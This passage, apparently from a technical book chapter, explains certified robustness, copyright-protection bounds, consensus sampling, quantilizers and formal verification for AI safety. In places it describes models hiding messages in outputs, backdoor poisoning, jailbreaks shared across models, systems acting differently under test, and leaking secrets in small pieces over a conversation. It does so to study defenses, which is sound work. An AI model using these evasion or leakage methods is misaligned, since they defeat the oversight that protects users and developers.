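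*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact robustness guarantee for Gaussian noise. Its smoothed classifier adds noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. Changing the image by a distance r moves the centre of the bell curve by r, just as Jane's gradient moves the centre in a step of DP-SGD.

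Some set of noisy images leads the network to choose class A. The worst such set with total probability p_A is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the change, with the change pushing the bell curve towards the other side. After the change, its probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two limits meet when

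r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

and the prediction cannot change at any smaller distance. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes this type of analysis as the best performer among the ways of certifying a smoothed classifier.

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. This is more than three times the distance obtained through ε and δ with the same noise and network. At r = 0.5, class A's probability could fall from 90% to 61%, but A would still be the predicted class. More noise makes a larger radius possible, but the network then has to recognise noisier images.

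The program has to estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious lower limit on the estimate. If all 10,000 copies give class A, the largest radius it can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 1.6 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies it is about 1.9, so ten times the computation increases the radius by less than a fifth.

### How small a certified change is

An ImageNet photograph at the usual size has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, which is a third of one of the 255 brightness steps on a screen. The same change made to a single colour value of one pixel can cover half its range. Turning one black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the certificate.

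Cohen and colleagues classified 49% of ImageNet test images correctly with a certificate of radius 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an image-generating model to remove the added noise before classification. Both results cover only changes within this tiny radius. Slightly rotating or cropping a photograph can produce a much larger distance from the original while leaving its subject obvious.

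Other certificates guarantee protection when a limited number of pixels change by any amount. Levine and Feizi report that an earlier method could protect the median ImageNet image against a change to one pixel, and that their own method could protect it against changes to 16. These certificates cover large changes to a few pixels but not a slight change to the whole image.

Smoothing can also be applied to an entire training set. Weber and colleagues tried this by adding noise to every training image. Levine and Feizi point out that, for a set of 13,007 digit images, the largest certificate covered a change equivalent to about two pixels across all the images combined.

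*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with random selection of training examples. It assumes separate limits on how many examples the attacker changes and how far he changes each image, each label, and the test image. The certificate needs only an upper limit on how different the noisy data can look before and after these changes. The framework can measure that difference in several ways, including one equivalent to finding δ for a given ε. Developers can therefore calculate the effect of each kind of noise separately and combine the results. The framework covers edits to existing examples, but not additions or removals.

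### Why text is harder

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness. Counting changed characters or words gives a definite distance, but it measures meaning badly, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence and rewriting every word can preserve its meaning. Adding Gaussian noise to a word doesn't produce another word, although a program can add the noise to the numbers that represent the word inside the network.

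Some methods hide random words instead, a technique that *CluCERT* (2025) lists among earlier work. Suppose a classifier labels a 100-word text many times, each time seeing only ten words chosen at random, and returns the most common label. If an attacker replaces four words, about 35% of these samples contain at least one replacement, so the attack can move at most 35 percentage points from the leading label to the runner-up. If the labels started at 90% and 10%, the leader still wins by at least 55 to 45. With five replacements, about 42% of the samples are affected, so the runner-up could win and the certificate fails.

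In differential privacy terms, this is a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 0.35. Such a large δ would be unacceptable for privacy, but the certificate still holds if the leading label is far enough ahead.

In this example, the classifier must be right 90% of the time when it sees only a tenth of the text. That may be possible for the topic of an article, but not for a question whose meaning depends on one word. The calculation assumes that the attacker replaces words without adding or removing any. It treats replacing a word with a harmless synonym as the same size of change as replacing it with a word that reverses the meaning.

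According to *CluCERT*, smoothing is much less developed for text than for images, and earlier methods are slow because they call a large language model many times. Its method groups and filters the altered versions of a text to speed up certification and increase the certified distance. It calculates that distance for the filtered text, so the user also needs to know how changes to the original could affect what the filter keeps.

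*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the standard theorem applies to choosing a class, whereas a language model generates a sequence of tokens. One solution is to sort the answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certify the class. The certificate then depends on how accurately a program sorts the answers. Standard smoothing also needs tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each input. At one second per answer, 100,000 samples would take about 28 hours on one machine. The paper studies how far developers can reduce the number of samples, but its certificates cover only changes to the image in a prompt, not to the text.

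Certificates are easier to obtain when text comes in natural units, such as documents. Some systems search for documents and answer from what they find. Ghitu and Wicker describe work by Xiang and colleagues (2024) that protects these systems against corrupted documents. The system reads each document separately and then combines the results. In the simplest version, ten documents produce ten answers and the system returns the most common one. If eight documents give one answer and two give another, altering any two documents cannot change the outcome, whatever the attacker writes in them. Altering three could produce a tie. The certificate does not cover changes to the user's question, because all ten answers depend on it.

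## Limiting what a model outputs by comparing it with other models

One family of guarantees limits how often a chatbot gives harmful answers without requiring a formal definition of harm. The developer compares the chatbot with a reference, which is another model or procedure that people already trust, and proves that no output is more than R times as likely from the chatbot as from the reference. Adding up this inequality over any set of outputs gives the same limit for the set, so the limit applies to harmful outputs however anyone defines them. If the reference gives dangerous instructions in one answer out of a million and R is 10, the chatbot does so in at most one out of 100,000.

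This bound is one direction of the inequality that defines differential privacy, with R in place of e^ε and δ = 0. In differential privacy, the reference is the same procedure run without one record, but the right reference for harmful outputs is much less obvious.

### Copyright and the model without access

Copyright law suggests a reference. In the United States, someone who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the original work and that the two works are substantially similar. Two poets who happen to write the same poem independently have not infringed each other's copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model with one that had no access to the work in question. For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every such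 work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x).

The chance that p produces something substantially similar to C is then at most 2^k times the chance that a model without access would produce it by accident. For a page of prose, an accidental match is so unlikely that the bound stays small even when k is large.

Nobody could train a separate safe model for every copyrighted work, but two models are enough if each work appears in only one training example. The developers split the data into halves and train a model on each, q₁ and q₂. At least one of them has never seen C, whichever work C is. They then combine the two into

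p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the minimums over all outputs. Z(x) measures how much the two models overlap. It is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they have no output in common. The combined model never gives an output more than 1/Z(x) times the probability that either half-model gives it, so k is at most log₂(1/Z(x)).

Suppose that each half-model recites a different memorised song half the time and that the two otherwise behave identically. Each song is in only one half of the data, so the minimum is zero for both songs and the combined model never recites either. Z is 1/2 and k is 1 bit. If a work may appear in up to m examples, the developers need to split the data into m + 1 parts to be sure that at least one part doesn't contain it.

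Vyas and colleagues tested a variant that generates images from a model trained on all the data and rejects any image to which this model assigns a far higher probability than one of the half-models does. They added copies of two photographs to CIFAR-10 until the copies made up about 2% of the training images. The filter rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy. The proven k was about 501 bits, which allows an image's probability to increase by a factor of more than 10^150. Even with that increase, an exact copy would be extremely unlikely, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that an image of this kind contains about 7,680 bits of information. The bound gives weaker protection against close imitations, because there are so many of them.

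They also trained pairs of language models on separate parts of a web text collection and combined them token by token. For models with 350 million parameters, k averaged 0.228 bits per token, and the combined model predicted text slightly better than either original. Over 500 tokens, this comes to 114 bits, a factor of about 2 × 10³⁴. They measured about 1,600 bits in 500 tokens of ordinary text, so if the average is typical, word-for-word copying remains very unlikely.

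The same factor would be useless for safety, because a harmful answer may be a single word, while a copyright violation requires a long match. If the reference model gave dangerous advice once in a billion answers, multiplying that probability by 2 × 10³⁴ would leave no limit.

### Copying that the definition permits

A near access-free model can still recite its training data, as Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves in two ways.

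The first uses a prompt for which k is large. Suppose a user describes the plot of a children's book. One half-model has memorised the book and outputs it with probability one, while the other would output it with probability one in a trillion. The minimum is one in a trillion for the book and zero for everything else, so dividing by Z(x) raises the book's probability back to one. The theorem still holds, with k at about 40 bits for this prompt. Cohen, who credits the underlying observation to Thomas Steinke, shows that the construction can fail this way for any work that can be identified from its ideas alone. Copyright does not protect ideas, so the user has not copied anything by describing them.

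The second way works even if k is small for every prompt. For example, suppose the reference is a fair coin and the model answers the prompt "number i" with the i-th bit of its training data. The model gives the correct bit with probability 1 and the coin gives it with probability 1/2, so k is only 1. A user who asks for every bit recovers the entire dataset. With a smaller k, the model can give the correct bit only slightly more often than the wrong one, but the user can repeat each prompt and take the majority answer.

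Cohen calls a training method tainted if one fixed procedure, given only the ideas of a work in the dataset, can almost always extract copied material, whatever the dataset is. The person following the procedure cannot be at fault, because she does not know what the dataset contains. A useful definition of copyright protection should rule out tainted methods, but near access-freeness does not.

Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may help in many natural settings. But Li, Shen and Kawaguchi reliably obtained infringing pictures by repeatedly prompting image generators protected in this way, although Cohen notes that they tested a modified version of the algorithm. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann also raise the legal objection that a copier cannot defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied the work from somewhere else. If a song is in both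 halves of the data, both half-models may reproduce it, and a small k then does not protect the songwriter.

### How private training helps a careful user

Cohen's alternative compares what a user produces after any number of prompts with what she would have produced in a "clean room". The name comes from an engineering practice in which a team receives the specifications of a rival's product but never sees the product. Here, the clean room contains a model trained without the copyrighted work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work, her chance of producing something too similar to it in the clean room is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying any copyrighted work when she uses the real model.

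Differentially private training has this property if no copyrighted work is the source of more than one item in the training data. Cohen calls such a dataset "golden". Removing a work and everything derived from it then changes at most one item. Whatever the user does with the model is post-processing, so her chance of copying that work is at most e^ε·β + δ, however many questions she asks. Adding this up over the N copyrighted works in the data, plus β for works outside it, gives

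κ = (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ.

For a fine-tuning set with 20,000 works, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁹, a user with a β of one in a billion has at most a 0.017% chance of copying. The guarantee weakens quickly as the dataset grows. With 200,000 works and ε = 5, β must be about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to keep the risk below 10%, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ to keep it below one in a billion. Cohen's own figures for these two cases, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, are larger than the formula allows. A δ of 0.00001, common in experiments, would make the guarantee vacuous, since 200,000 times 0.00001 is 2.

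Cohen conjectures that a conscientious person could reach a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, but nobody, including the user, can check this. Web text also can't provide a golden dataset for pretraining, because a popular song may appear on thousands of pages. Cohen thinks a golden dataset with tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive. Cohen also suggests that when copying occurs anyway, the model's provider should pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts can establish by examining the data.

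### Consensus sampling

Near access-freeness compares models that one developer trained on parts of the same data. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to models from different sources, some of which may be malicious. The user assumes that at least s of the models are safe, without having to know which ones. She also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. For each prompt, the program does the following:

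1. It picks one of the models at random and draws an output y from it.
2. It calculates how likely each model was to produce y, and sorts these probabilities.
3. It divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all of them, and returns y with a probability equal to the result.
4. If it does not return y, it starts again. After R failures it abstains, which means that it gives no answer.

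Step 3 is unlikely to accept an output if only one model assigns it a high probability, and always accepts an output if all the models assign it the same probability. The program does not examine the output's content.

The risk theorem follows from steps 1 to 3. In each round, the program draws y with a probability equal to the average over all the models, and step 3 reduces this to the average of the s smallest. That cannot exceed the average over any particular group of s models, including the safest ones. After R rounds,

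chance of a harmful output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models,

whatever the other models do. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the program behaves as if it had drawn R outputs from the safe models and let an adversary choose which one to return, or none.

A small example has three models and three possible outputs, a, b and u, where u is unsafe. Two of the models are assumed to be safe, so s = 2.

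| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 60% |
| b | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 60% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0% |

Picking a model at random would return u a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returns it. Each round returns a and b with probability 0.2 each, so the chance of getting an answer in one round, again called Z, is 0.4. With R rounds, the program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, or 0.6^R, which is 60% for one round, 8% for five and 0.6% for ten.

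The theorem's upper limit can be higher than the actual risk. If Models 1 and 2 each produced u once in 1,000 answers, the limit after ten rounds would be 1%, but the program would return u about 0.25% of the time.

How often the program abstains depends on the overlap between the two safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 in the example. When two of three models are safe, Z is at least half the overlap, so Model 3 already causes as much abstention as any adversary could. Kalai and colleagues prove a similar bound whenever a majority of the models are safe. The risk theorem holds even without a safe majority, but the malicious models may then be able to make the program abstain every time. Kalai and colleagues also show that no other rule can do better on worst-case risk and abstention together.

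### A small test with hidden messages

Some flaws, such as messages hidden in ordinary-looking outputs, provably cannot be detected by inspecting the outputs. Consensus sampling can still block them, because a model that hides a message gives its output an unusually high probability.

Kalai and colleagues tried this with Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm, they used two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder could read the number from all 150 images from the third source. The table shows the results with 95% confidence intervals.

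| Method | No image returned | Image with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Source picked at random | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check. Their adversary was deterministic, so, like Model 3 in the example above, it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image a probability of 0. That made it about as easy to reject as an adversary can be. Thirty prompts are also too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

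The test also avoided the main difficulty, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. Two models from different companies would agree far less. With complete overlap, the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and all four fall within the measured intervals.

In a second test, one of three sources hid a message in strings of 64 random bits. When the message was one bit long, consensus sampling could do little to suppress it, because a random string matches a one-bit message half the time. Longer messages were less likely to appear by chance, so consensus sampling suppressed them more strongly.

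### Overlap shrinks with length

Long answers are a serious problem for consensus sampling, and the Bhattacharyya coefficient helps to show why. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities. The coefficient is never smaller than the overlap, because the smaller of two probabilities cannot exceed the square root of their product. If the tokens of a text are independent, the text's coefficient is the product of the tokens' coefficients.

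The two safe models in the example have a coefficient of 0.98. If two language models were that similar at every token, the coefficient after 500 tokens would be 0.98^500, so the overlap would be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁵. With a third, malicious model like the one in the example, Z would be at most half of this. The program would then need about 34,000 rounds to answer half of all prompts, and in each round it would have to write a 500-token text and calculate its probability under all three models. The risk could be up to 34,000 times that of the safe models. With 1,000-token texts, the program would need more than 800 million rounds.

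Tokens in real text are not independent, which may increase the overlap between models. Two models may differ in how often they use a certain style of punctuation, but once a text has begun in one style, both are likely to continue in it. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless accept that even harmless language models may overlap very little.

They suggest several remedies. Short answers with a fixed form, such as yes or no or a chemical formula, overlap more naturally. For longer answers, each large model could write a short hint, and a small model that is probably too weak to hide anything would then write the answer. Developers could also relax the acceptance rule by a factor of 2^L, which makes abstention much rarer but multiplies the proven limit on risk by the same factor.

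### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, reliable consensus sampling, that always gives an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps a list of the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes up to s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the probabilities the models gave it, leaving out the s lowest. It then returns the output with the highest total.

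This fallback adds the term (1 − Z)^R · ρ to the risk limit, where ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper treats the term as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows, which is reasonable if the models overlap well. But with the overlap calculated for 500 tokens and R = 10, the program would use the fallback more than 99.9% of the time, and the safe models' risk does not limit ρ.

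The example with a, b and u shows what can go wrong. With R = 2, both rounds fail 36% of the time. The list then has two outputs, and both remain candidates. The program counts only the largest probability for each, which is 0.6 for a or b and 1 for u. It therefore returns u whenever u is on the list, which happens in about 29% of all runs. Ordinary consensus sampling never returns u, and picking a model at random returns it 33% of the time. In this example, raising R to 10 lowers the program's rate to about 0.015%.

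The paper's simulations used probabilities based on the outputs of three Qwen models, with altered versions as the unsafe models. The "safe rate", the share of final responses that came from safe models, rose from 12.6% with consensus sampling to 77.4% with the new method. Most of this gain comes from the new method answering where consensus sampling would abstain, which it did 76% of the time. If both rates are shares of all runs, the share of responses from unsafe models nearly doubled, from about 12% to 23%. Consensus sampling is therefore the better choice for a user who can tolerate a missing answer better than a harmful one.

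### Many answers and shared flaws

The risk theorem covers one answer to one prompt. Suppose that R = 4 and that the safe models give a harmful answer one time in a million. If a single harmful answer is enough to cause all the damage, the risk grows in proportion to the number of answers, T, and is at most 0.04% over 100 answers.

The guarantee is weaker for harm that builds up over a conversation. A malicious model might reveal a secret in pieces, or lead someone through a dangerous procedure one harmless-looking step at a time. Each answer can multiply the probability of the whole sequence by R, so the limit grows as R^T over T answers, just as epsilons add up in differential privacy. With R = 4, the factor is about a million after ten answers and a trillion after twenty. If the safe models would produce the harmful sequence once in a trillion conversations, the theorem gives no protection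 by the twentieth answer.

Kalai and colleagues also measure this as leaked information. An adversary can communicate at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer beyond what the safe models would reveal, or 2.3 bits at R = 4. Each credit card number in the image test took up 67 bits, so the limit would allow an entire number to leak over 29 answers.

The models assumed to be safe must also be safe on the given prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training, and some jailbreaks work on many models from different developers. If all the models give the harmful answer, consensus sampling returns it. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, where a secret phrase triggers bad behaviour, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more models than the user allowed for. But this may be easier than it sounds. Souly and colleagues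 needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, and if several companies collect the same web pages, one set of documents could reach all their models.

Developers choosing which models to combine must trade off independence against overlap. Models built by separate teams with different methods are less likely to share a flaw, but their outputs also overlap less. Running one model with several different instructions produces much more overlap, but all the versions share any flaw in the model's training.

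### Choosing the best from a trusted source

A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016), has a guarantee of the same form but needs only one reference. Taylor was concerned that a system that always takes the highest-scoring action may find one that scores well only because the score leaves out part of the intended goal. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what a competent person might do. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the distribution's probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its original probability.

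A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. With q = 1%, a disaster that the trusted person would cause once in a million actions has a probability of at most one in 10,000, even if the score rewards it. Drawing 100 actions from the trusted distribution and taking the one with the best score is a simple approximation with the same limit, a factor of 100. Consensus sampling is similar in that it behaves as if an adversary chose among R outputs from the safe models, while a quantilizer chooses by a score that may be faulty.

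A quantilizer needs no agreement between models and never has to abstain, but somebody must know in advance which source to trust. Consensus sampling requires only that enough of the models are safe. With both methods, the factor by which harm can become more likely multiplies over a series of actions, so a quantilizer with q = 1% that takes three actions could make a harmful sequence a million times as likely as it is under the trusted source.

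The limit applies to good outputs as well as bad ones. If the trusted person would solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% can solve it at most 1% of the time. Raising the limit enough to make such solutions common would also allow equally rare disasters to become common, because the guarantee includes no definition of harm to distinguish them. Consensus sampling has the same drawback, since it would reject a brilliant answer that only one of the models could have written. The probabilities alone can't rule out that this model is the malicious one.

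## Proofs about the behaviour of whole AI systems

Consensus sampling and quantilizers limit harm relative to an already trusted source. Some researchers instead want an absolute guarantee, a mathematical proof that an AI system will not cause certain stated harms. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this is the only path that guarantees control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They want people to have extremely high confidence in advance that AGI will be safe.

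One proposal would require an AGI to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, since an AGI can do harm only through actions in the world. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but a short program can check one mechanically. People could then use advice from an AGI without trusting the system or understanding how it works.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, turned this idea into a research programme with three components:

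- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The best certificate is a proof that covers every input. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a reliable upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate of that bound that converges as computing time grows. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. They want society to decide through collective deliberation how much risk the specification allows.

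Much of their case rests on the weakness of testing. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, and ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. Such a result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A sufficiently capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

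Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers could measure loads and the strength of steel, and the equivalent measurements for a chatbot are much less clear.

### A robot that needs permission to speed up

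A warehouse robot illustrates how the three components fit together. Suppose an AI drives the robot and chooses a new acceleration ten times a second. In the world model, the robot can always brake at 2 m/s² and obstacles stay still. The specification is that the robot never hits an obstacle. The robot needs v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, so a state is safe if the nearest obstacle ahead is at least that far away.

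A small program, the runtime monitor, checks each of the AI's choices before the motors receive it. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and the AI wants to accelerate at 1 m/s². In the next tenth of a second the robot would cover 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 m/s, and it would then need another 1.1025 metres to stop. The monitor therefore allows the acceleration only if the obstacle is at least 1.31 metres away. Otherwise, a backup controller brakes.

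The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a safe state, an approved action leads to another safe state, and braking from a safe state keeps the robot in one. It therefore never hits an obstacle, whatever the AI chooses. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the same arrangement of main controller, monitor and backup as one way to certify automated control of physical systems.

The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a wet floor halves the braking, a robot that was only just far enough away for the monitor to let it accelerate will hit the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s, even though the proof contains no error. The designers could assume the weaker braking from the start, which would raise the required distance to 2.41 metres.

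People also complicate the specification. Someone can walk into a robot that is standing still, so no controller can prevent all contact. The designers might instead require the robot to stop before anyone can touch it. Assuming that people may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s makes this guarantee more believable, but the robot becomes less useful because it then needs 5.7 metres of free space before it may accelerate, which it would rarely get in a busy warehouse.

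### Why exact checking is hard

The monitor works without analysing the AI, but sometimes no such simple check is available and the verifier has to examine the neural network itself. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons.

These are ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that a verifier can check easily. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible patterns of activity.

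There is probably no general shortcut. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Two more neurons per variable can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which for values between 0 and 1 is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Anyone who can decide whether all these quantities can be zero at once can therefore solve the 3-SAT problem. A fast method for every 3-SAT problem would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Computer scientists call exact verification NP-hard for this reason.

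*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that uses networks of this kind. Its designer generated 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the organisers know the right answers and can catch faulty verifiers.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and verifiers can often do much better. For example, a verifier might need to prove that a network computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives an upper limit of 2, which is too high. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. On each side, one neuron outputs 0, so the limit falls to 1, which completes the proof. The leading verifiers use this method, called branch and bound, with much tighter limits at each stage. They become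 too slow when too many neurons need splitting, since each split can double the work.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The original tests on ACAS Xu took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem.

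The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Transformers are harder to verify, so their test set uses deliberately shallow and narrow vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. These label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the task is to prove that changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label. VaultGemma, which is small for a language model, has more than 13,000 times as many parameters. Randomised smoothing can certify larger classifiers because it needs only their outputs.

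Developers can train networks to be easier to verify. In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, the standard model classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255. It reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. As with differential privacy, a stronger guarantee reduces accuracy. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, with 35.5% certified.

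Bugs in a verifier's code can also make its answers unreliable. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, including the winner, which gave one. Rounding is a problem too, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on a computer that rounds. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that an independent program can check.

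### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Testing every input also yields a proof, if the inputs are few enough. In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network has learned, to look for shorter proofs. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ inputs, or nearly 17 million. If the network finds the largest number by giving more attention to larger ones, a single worst-case calculation can cover many of those inputs.

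Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs needed a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds on its accuracy. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof that avoids checking inputs one by one has to assume these errors all add up in the worst direction, which loosens the bound.

Wilson Wu and colleagues later studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. But the task has only 14,400 possible inputs, each with a known right answer, while a language model can receive far more inputs, not all of which have a known right answer.

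Another option is to replace the network. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a program that extracts the algorithm a network has learned and writes it out as Python code. In what he calls a toy example, his team then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the training data. The proof covers only the code, so developers who kept using the network would also have to prove that it always gives the same output as the code.

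### Safeguarded AI changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started its Safeguarded AI programme to try guaranteed safe AI on real problems. The programme, first led by Dalrymple, has been running since mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

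Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons for changing the plan. First, AI advanced faster than ARIA had expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that better tools for general AI systems seemed more useful than specialised systems trained to use them. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient.

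The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann points to HACMS, an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme's verified components, including an operating system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, one of which was a crewed helicopter.

Neither reason for the change suggests that the mathematics failed. But the near-term goal has shifted from proving things about an AI's behaviour to proving things about software that an AI helps to write, which is a more familiar problem. Ammann's May 2026 plan sets out ambitions for energy grids, supply chains and medical devices, but HACMS is still its main evidence that verified systems can survive in the real world.

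### Can anyone write down what counts as harm?

The robot's specification needed revision as soon as people entered the warehouse. A specification for a general assistant would have to cover bad medical advice, fraud, manipulation and harms nobody has thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. They cite theoretical proposals for defining both, and suggest using several specifications together or defining harm separately for each setting.

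Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing. This resembles differential privacy, which also compares two situations, but differential privacy covers every set of outputs, so nobody has to define which outputs are bad. Ammann's version still requires a list of harmful outcomes and a model that predicts them.

A test set called safeNLP shows how much is lost when language is turned into mathematics. Half of it concerns people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other half concerns medical questions. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier must prove that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gives every point in the box the same label.

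The box only approximates the set of sentences with this meaning. It may leave out some rewordings and include sentences that mean something else. The proof also doesn't cover the larger language model that converts the sentences into numbers. Even a flawless proof can therefore provide little assurance about how a chatbot will handle the next question.

The objection is much weaker where engineers already work with precise limits, such as limits on the voltage of a power line. A general assistant has no agreed limits of this kind.

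### What world models leave out

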